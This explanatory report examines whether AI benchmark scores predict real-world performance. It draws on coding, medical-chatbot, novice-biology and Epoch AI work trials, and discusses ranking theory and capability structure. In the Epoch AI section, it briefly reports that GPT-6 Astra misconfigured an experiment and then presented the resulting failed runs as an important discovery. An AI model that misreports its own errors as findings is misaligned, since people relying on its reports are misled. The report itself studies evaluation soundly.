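These are the scores from the October launch. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the highest in its comparison. This score can differ from the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge, because a mergeable solution can still lose points for quality. Solutions that miss a blocker get zero and no solution can get more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable's solutions must have met all the blockers, and probably more did.

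FrontierCode is a closer proxy for a maintainer's decision than SWE-bench Verified, but it is still a proxy. Maintainers write the criteria, but programs and language models apply them. Dan Luu found on another benchmark that language models can grade code quality inconsistently. The criteria may also be stricter than normal practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the merged versions.

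Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Pro, but SWE-bench Pro is a weak standard for comparison, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". The best check would be to repeat METR's study with FrontierCode solutions, asking maintainers who have not seen the grading criteria which solutions they would merge.

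### People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

In a coding benchmark, the model works alone from a written bug report, but the value of a chatbot's medical advice also depends on what users tell it and what they do with its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom, gave them descriptions of medical problems, such as a persistent headache, and asked them to respond as if the problems were their own.

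Participants chose one of five responses to each case they were given, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. For each of the ten cases, three doctors had agreed on the best response and four others had listed the relevant conditions. About three-quarters of the participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest were a control group and used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a website they trusted. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

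| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models helping a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models helping a real person | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

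Information was lost in two places. First, people did not tell the models enough. Models given the full description named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but one came up in only about 69% of the conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

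Second, people often failed to use a correct suggestion. Relevant conditions came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the correct suggestions reached the final answer. The models made this harder by suggesting an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

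The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The loss can be written as a product:

share of right answers = a · b · c

Here a is how often the model names a relevant condition when given the full description, b is the share of those successes that remain when the user describes the symptoms incompletely, and c is the share of the remaining successes in which the user also chooses a relevant condition. The study's figures give roughly 0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50, or 34%. Perfect medical knowledge would raise a to 1, but if b and c stayed the same, the result would be only 36%. Asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation could improve the result much more. An exam doesn't measure either skill, because the question already contains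 the relevant facts and the model doesn't have to persuade anyone.

The conversation explains less of the error in choosing a response, such as calling an ambulance or booking a routine appointment. Even with the full description, the models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the corresponding cases. Sometimes a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict the results much better. They gave more consistent answers than real people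 and named the right conditions in different cases.

This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it may seem. The comparison covered only ten cases, and MedQA had six questions about one of the conditions, tinnitus. With six questions, the standard error of an 80% score is about 16 points. The comparison also tests whether a model that knows more about pneumonia than about gallstones helps people more with pneumonia, rather than whether people would do better with a model that has a higher overall score. Three models would be too few to show that.

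The participants were also not ill. Real symptoms are easier to describe than symptoms read about in a text, but fear and pain might make a conversation harder. The models are from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether the people using them will benefit.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on several written biology tests, including questions about planning laboratory work and working out why an experiment had failed. People concerned about biological weapons worried that such models might teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's help works for beginners in a real laboratory.

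The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. Participants received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

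The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis chosen after the trial, they combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

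The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Its planners had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The result does practically rule out a 40% completion rate for the group with models, because four successes among 77 people would then be almost impossible.

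The trial shows that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners much less than one might expect from test scores above those of experts, though it doesn't show that they were useless. This is partly because the tests used precise questions written by experts, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and the group with models requested the correct materials about as often as the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells.

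We can't infer from this trial whether a newer model that scores higher on a written biology test will help beginners. Better models could correct the wrong sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles in the DNA task. They might do less for someone who has never handled living cells, unless they could also watch through a camera. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do, partly because people are becoming more skilled at using models and newer systems include tools made for biology.

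### Evidence that scores and results rise together

METR's study of five models of very different ability also provides evidence in favour of benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the automated tests on 32% of the 95 sampled tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 54%. Maintainers also accepted many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes, so the large gain on the benchmark corresponded to a gain in acceptable work.

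Smaller gains in test score were a worse guide. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 63% of tasks, nine points more than Claude 3.7, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. They didn't like its code for most of the additional tasks it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only three points higher than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 had almost the same test score as these two models but wrote noticeably worse code. With 95 tasks, the standard error of each test score is about five points, so the score differences between the last three models could be luck.

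Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do in a job and checking periodically how well AI does them. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them. By October, the best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That test used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

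Scores on ordinary benchmarks and results on the Remote Labor Index rose over the same months, so progress on benchmarks has coincided with progress on real work. This is fairly weak evidence for any particular benchmark, because newer models are better at most things. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative.

Epoch AI's October results allow a small comparison of that kind. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on the index, with Claude Fable 5.1 slightly behind. On the work tasks, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first. Both models therefore did well on both measures, but Astra's small lead over Fable 5.1 on the index did not appear in the work results.

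One task in this test is the clearest case of a good result carrying over into real use. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Hong, Burnham and Bye removed the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts. The result probably carried over so directly because the test used Epoch AI's own work and its own standard of quality.

Work on the other tasks met only some of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye write that each piece would have been rejected or sent back if an employee had submitted it, and that meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean a task is 65% of the way to automation. The unmet criteria may be the difficult ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an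 important discovery about the models.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on the index. A higher score can thus indicate better work without showing that the work is good enough to use. For many jobs, whether the work is good enough matters more, because someone still has to find and correct the mistakes.

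### Missing ability or the wrong setting?

A model that does well on a benchmark but badly in real use may lack the ability that people inferred from its score, or it may have the ability but not show it in that setting. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the same model in different settings.

The medical study tested the models both with real users and with all the facts provided. With all the facts, the models could name relevant conditions, so their low results on this task with real users came mostly from the setting. They were much less able to judge how urgently someone needed care, even with all the facts, so their difficulty with that task was partly due to a lack of ability.

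METR's study can't clearly show whether the models lacked the skill to write acceptable code or lacked information about what the project wanted, because they always worked without feedback. Researchers could test this by passing on the maintainers' comments and letting the models revise. If maintainers then accepted nearly all the changes that had passed the tests, the models had mainly lacked information. If the revised changes still broke other parts of the software, the models probably lacked the skill.

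In the biology trial, both explanations seem to apply. The wrong DNA sequences were the models' errors. But 40% of the people who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells that were growing poorly might have helped a model give advice. Researchers could give the same models to experienced biologists, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If the biologists improved a lot and the beginners did not, the beginners' difficulty in using the models would probably explain their lack of improvement. Using the models more doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since the people who used them most were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

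A health service that wants to offer patients a chatbot has less need to know which explanation is right. A trial with patients is the best evidence of how they will do with that chatbot, whatever the cause of a poor result. The explanation matters more to someone judging whether a model is dangerous. If the model lacks an ability, only a better model or better tools can supply it, but if the setting caused the poor result, the setting can change while the model stays the same. For example, the beginners in the biology trial had four hours of training in how to use language models, and someone determined to cause harm could practise for much longer.

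## Why can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which is better, and a benchmark can show that even if both scores are wrong. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls model rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

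Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints. In his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he warns that developers can end up building models around the quirks of a test, which makes the models look more capable than they are. In an October 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test questions away, because people who reuse a test can gradually tune their programs to it. Researchers instead put the tests on the internet and competed on them for years. The field kept advancing, even though the theory implied that the results would become worthless.

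### Errors that every model shares

An error leaves the order of the models unchanged if it affects them all equally. If a strict answer format lowers every model's score by five points, the best model still comes first. The error doesn't have to be the same size for each model, as long as a better model always scores higher than a worse one.

Randomly wrong labels work this way. Suppose three programs sort photographs into ten categories, and 10% of the photographs have a wrong label chosen at random. A program gets a mark when it is right about a correctly labelled photograph. Occasionally it also gets one by making a mistake that happens to match a wrong label. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, a program with true accuracy a has an expected score of

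s = 0.9 · a + 0.1 · (1 − a) / 9

| Program | True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.1% |
| B | 80% | 72.2% |
| C | 70% | 63.3% |

Every score is about seven to nine points too low, but the order is right. The gaps have shrunk from 10 points to 8.9. More wrong labels would shrink them further, but the expected order would stay the same until 90% of the labels were wrong, when every program would score 10%.

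Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between two programs, and chance can more easily hide a smaller gap, so a test with wrong labels has to be larger. If each program gets its own sample, a test with correct labels needs about 12,600 photographs per program to separate 80% accuracy from 81% by two standard errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it needs about 20,100.

According to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models with a fixed labelling budget is to collect only one label per item. Suppose labellers sort photographs into two categories, each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, and the budget covers 3,000 labels. With three labels for each of 1,000 photographs, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and models that are 80% and 70% accurate score 9.4 points apart, with a standard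 error of about 2.0. With one label for each of 3,000 photographs, 10% of the labels are wrong and the gap narrows to 8 points, but the standard error falls to 1.2, so the test separates the models more clearly.

None of this holds if the errors favour particular models, as when a weaker model has memorised some of the wrong labels. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that faulty benchmarks can, in practice, rank weaker models above stronger ones. So to judge whether a ranking is reliable, one has to know whether the errors affect all the models equally, as well as the error rate.

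### The evidence from image recognition

Image recognition was a good place to test Hardt's thesis because researchers had used the same few tests heavily. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and ships. If researchers had tuned their programs to the particular test pictures, the programs should do worse on new ones, and the most heavily tuned should lose the most, which would change the ranking.

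Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested programs on new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. Programs were less accurate on both new sets, by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but those that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. In one version of the new ImageNet test, none of the 13 leading programs moved by more than one place, although their scores also fell by at most a point. The programs that swapped places had been nearly tied on the old test. Recht and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy to slightly harder pictures rather than to overuse of the old tests.

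Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models also rank much the same on ImageNet under different scoring rules, whether they get one guess or five, and whether the scoring accepts one label per picture or several. This is reassuring because about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label.

But the rebuilt tests had a lot in common with the originals, including the categories and the source of the pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) therefore built *ImageNot*, a dataset meant to be as different from ImageNet as possible. It is the same size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each, but it shares no categories with ImageNet. Instead of ImageNet's 147 kinds of dog, for example, it has things such as cleats and batter. They took the pictures from the web and labeled them by having a language model match captions to dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels,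 so many of them are wrong.

They then took nine influential program designs, from AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, to designs from the early 2020s, and trained each from scratch on ImageNot. They allowed the same amount of adjustment to each design's settings, so they could not keep adjusting one until it ranked where they expected. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 362,880. The best design was also about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

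This is strong evidence that the large advances of the ImageNet years were not specific to ImageNet, but weaker evidence about small differences, because the nine designs are landmarks spread over a decade. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same designs on CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but many of the best designs scored too closely to rank. An earlier study also found that the order was less consistent on some smaller and older datasets, though scores on them still correlated strongly with scores on ImageNet.

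Two benchmarks can consistently rank models in the same order without measuring the ability they are named for. ImageNet and ImageNot both test whether a model can name what a picture shows. If "seeing" also includes judging distances or noticing that a glass is about to fall, the two tests could produce identical rankings without testing either skill. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against using their result to justify treating scores as measures of what a model can do.

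### Models that have practised for the test

In the ImageNet competition, all the teams trained their models on the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data and mostly keep it secret, so some models have been trained on much more material resembling a given test than others have.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training on the test task from contamination. A contaminated model has seen the test questions, whereas a model trained on the test task has practised similar ones. For example, a developer may add questions and answers to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it can change which model ranks first.

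They tested 56 models on GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems, and on MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the amount of computing used to train it. Models score at the level of random guessing, r, until log C reaches c, and then improve at the rate α as log C increases. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computing. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

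Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, giving it a short extra round of training on a particular task. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and afterwards θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models' rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (maximum 21) and 4.8 on MMLU (maximum 16).

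Another experiment suggests that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, without necessarily learning more about the subjects tested. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks for a letter. A test can instead leave out the list and check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU this second way, the newer models lost their advantage. On two other benchmarks that normally use the second method, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's style. Memorised questions could not easily explain this pattern, since the questions were the same in both formats.

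The result for maths is harder to interpret. Practice with multiple-choice questions mostly teaches the format, but 600,000 maths problems probably also teach some maths. If newer models had learned more maths from their original training data, the extra training could have helped older models catch up in real skill. The 19-point advantage may therefore have partly reflected real skill. All 56 models are now old, and none had more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

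### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The equivalent for language models is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 with the extra training. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without the training and 88% with it, on average. Agreement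 rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Agreement between benchmarks makes the new ranking more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model on a task that no benchmark covers, because a model that does well on one task after training will probably do well on others. But it doesn't prove that the ranking is correct. The group publishes these rankings on a leaderboard called LM-Harmony.

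Someone who wants to use a model as it comes has less reason to prefer the corrected ranking. A business that wants a model to answer customers' questions benefits if the model has already practised doing so. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They say their method measures a model's potential, and they recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready for use.

The correction also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark, and they tried three training settings for each. To limit the computation, they left out models with more than 14 billion parameters. Erkan, at the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a faster version that leaves the model unchanged and trains only ten strings of numbers to put in front of each question, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion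 parameters. Suitable practice data can be harder to find than computing power, since many newer benchmarks come without any. Heckel (2026), in *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks*, adds that the results vary with the data chosen.

Outsiders usually can't apply the correction to the best-known commercial models. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and even Erkan's method needs access to the model's internal workings. Companies with closed models let customers send questions and receive answers, but some don't easily allow fine-tuning. Outsiders also can't estimate how much a closed model has practised, because they can't see its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, a 2025 position paper, found information on a simpler matter, whether the model had trained on the test data itself, for only 9 of 30 models.

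Developers could apply the correction themselves, or let a trusted tester do so. *Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical reason why this might improve developers' behaviour. It treats a leaderboard as a game between developers and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer can gain by changing its strategy alone. In this analysis, current benchmarks have no such equilibrium, so some developer always has a reason to change how it prepares for the test. If the tester tunes every model first, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by underlying quality.

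### Combining many tasks

Many language model benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, which creates a problem that preparing the models better would not fully solve. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system of a certain kind can have all the properties people would want. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks that use only each task's ranking of the models. Suppose there are at least three tasks and three models, and the tasks may rank the models in any order. No rule for combining the rankings can then meet all of these conditions:

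- No single task always decides the result.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

HELM, a large collection of language tasks, ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a task. This rule violates the last condition. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and someone then adds a weak model, C. The order is A, B, C on those three tasks and B, C, A on the other two.

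| Model | Win rate before C is added | Win rate after C is added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| B | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| C | – | 2 of 10 (20%) |

B now ranks first, although A still beats it on the same three tasks. C never beats B, so adding C gives B five more wins but A only three. The choice of which weak models to include could therefore change which model ranks first.

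Ranking models by their average score avoids this problem, since a new model doesn't change anyone else's average. But averages depend on how far apart the scores on each task are, so random label errors can change the combined ranking even if they don't change the order on any task. Suppose A scores 90% and B 80% on one task, and A scores 50% and B 58% on another. A has the better average, 70% to 69%. If half the labels on the first task become random, and an answer matches a random label a quarter of the time, the scores there become 57.5% and 52.5%. B now has the better average, 55.25% to 53.75%, because A's lead on the first task has halved.

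Zhang and Hardt measured how much such changes could matter in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. The more the models' order differed from task to task, the more the combined ranking could change. On OpenLLM, whose tasks range from common sense to maths, one model could move about 45 places out of 100, even when at least half the labels on every task were left intact. ImageNet, which they split into 20 similar tasks for comparison, was among the most stable. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the length of the top group.

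These are close to worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the most disruptive changes. Ordinary label errors or a typical new model would usually be less disruptive. They also observed the trade-off in existing benchmarks and did not derive it from Arrow's theorem, which doesn't cover averages. Still, it makes sense that diverse tasks give a less stable order. If model A is better at maths and model B at translation, which is better overall depends on how much each task counts, and the benchmark's designers have to decide that. A translation agency would do better to look at the translation scores than at the overall ranking.

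Rankings may also become less reliable when language models do the grading. Hardt notes that such judges favour their own answers. Researchers can correct some of this bias by comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with correct labels from people. But if the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

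### What a ranking leaves open

Even a correct ranking doesn't show how much of a job a model can do. Three models that can do 90%, 80% and 70% of it rank in the same order as three that can do 9%, 8% and 7%. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records needs to know how often the best one leaves out an allergy, and it can't learn that from a leaderboard ranking. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and even the best didn't meet its standard for employees.

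The same limit applies to tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can correctly answer 75% of questions about making a weapon. If 10% of the test's labels are wrong, as with the photographs, a model that can answer 80% will score about 72% and appear below the threshold. The ranking of models would still be correct, but the developer would wrongly conclude that this model doesn't need the extra safeguards.

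A ranking can help people judge whether a model is safe if there is outside evidence about another model on it. If a careful trial has shown that one model gives novices no useful help with a weapon, a model that ranks well below it on relevant tests is probably safe in that respect. A model that ranks above it might be slightly more capable or far more dangerous, and finding out which would require another trial.

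## Do benchmarks for different abilities measure different things?

Leaderboards usually give a model separate scores for maths, coding and reasoning, as if these were separate abilities. If they are, a model's rank on one maths benchmark should predict its rank on another maths benchmark better than it predicts its rank on a coding benchmark. To check this, Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks from its database into maths, coding, reasoning and other. For each pair of benchmarks, it calculated a rank correlation, which compares how the two benchmarks order the models and ignores the gaps between their scores.

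The median correlation was 0.73 over all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's notes on the method swap the last two figures, presumably by mistake. Going by the squares of these correlations, two benchmarks share about 62% of the variation in models' ranks if they are in the same category and about 46% if they are not.

Because this gap is small, someone who knows how a model ranks on a maths benchmark can predict its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another maths benchmark. The label "maths" therefore adds little information. Desai and colleagues found even less separation. Among their 17 capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks of different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks of the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with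 the same task structure or scoring format agreed better than benchmarks of the same concept.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that its results for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose five models from 2020 and five from 2025 are tested on two benchmarks. The newer five fill the top five places on both, but within each group, the order on one benchmark is unrelated to the order on the other. The rank correlation across all ten models will still average 0.76.

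Comparing old and new models can also hide real differences between abilities. If the rankings within each group of five had a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0, the overall correlation would rise only from 0.76 to 0.95. Epoch AI's gap of 0.11 could hide a much larger one among models of the same age. The figures are noisy too, because some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks will show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

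### One large component and one small one

Principal component analysis shows how many separate dimensions a table of scores contains. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If 40 benchmarks all measured the same ability perfectly, the first component would account for all the variation, whereas if they measured 40 unrelated abilities equally well, each component would account for about a fortieth of it.

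In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of those scores. Epoch AI compared the other components with components from random data of the same shape to judge which were real. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

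A model scores high on the second component if, relative to its general level, it does unusually well at operating a computer or carrying out office tasks and unusually badly at understanding video and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

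Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled them in from the results of similar models, which may make the models look more regular than they are. But in studies that excluded models with missing scores, the first component explained even more of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that it explained 79.4% across 12 benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% across 10. Both used the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, so the second figure adds little independent support for the first. Epoch AI's collection also includes video and games, which may explain its lower share.

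The share of variation that the first component accounts for also seems to change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed four benchmarks of general knowledge, maths and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. With so few models, this is very weak evidence of a change.

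### Putting every benchmark on one scale

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one number can describe a model fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and a plain average would reward a model for having taken only easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore estimates how hard each benchmark is at the same time as how capable each model is, using the formula

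expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index value), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The estimates use only benchmark scores, not a model's age or size. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

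WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. For a model with an index value of 150, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.368, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59%. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model's expected score is 72%.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
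| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | Over 99% |

The last row applies the formula to the record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty well, because a gain of only about 13 index points takes a model from 20% to 80%, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. But ARC-AGI can no longer distinguish between the best models.

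The formula fits the scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted an earlier version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. A good fit was likely, because the formula was tested on the same scores it was fitted to, and any sensible index will fit well if the models span several years.

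The formula's errors also had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that different companies train their models for different things.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows such differences by recalculating the index from the benchmarks of one field. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for the cybersecurity index because the general index includes almost none in that field. "General capability" here means what the chosen benchmarks have in common, so choosing different benchmarks could change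 the order of the models somewhat. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a specialised model may have a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because newer models would do better at both maths and coding.

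The difference matters to anyone using a model for a task that no benchmark covers. Suppose a law firm wants a model to check leases written in Welsh, and no benchmark tests anything similar. A high index value is a good reason to expect good work in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer trained the model on similar tasks.

The history of language models gives some support to the deep explanation. Models that had only learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook programs designed for particular language tasks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split the performance of over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks into a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters, while most of the separate factors hardly rose. Making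 a model bigger does not target any particular ability, so this is roughly what one would expect if a single ability lay behind the scores.

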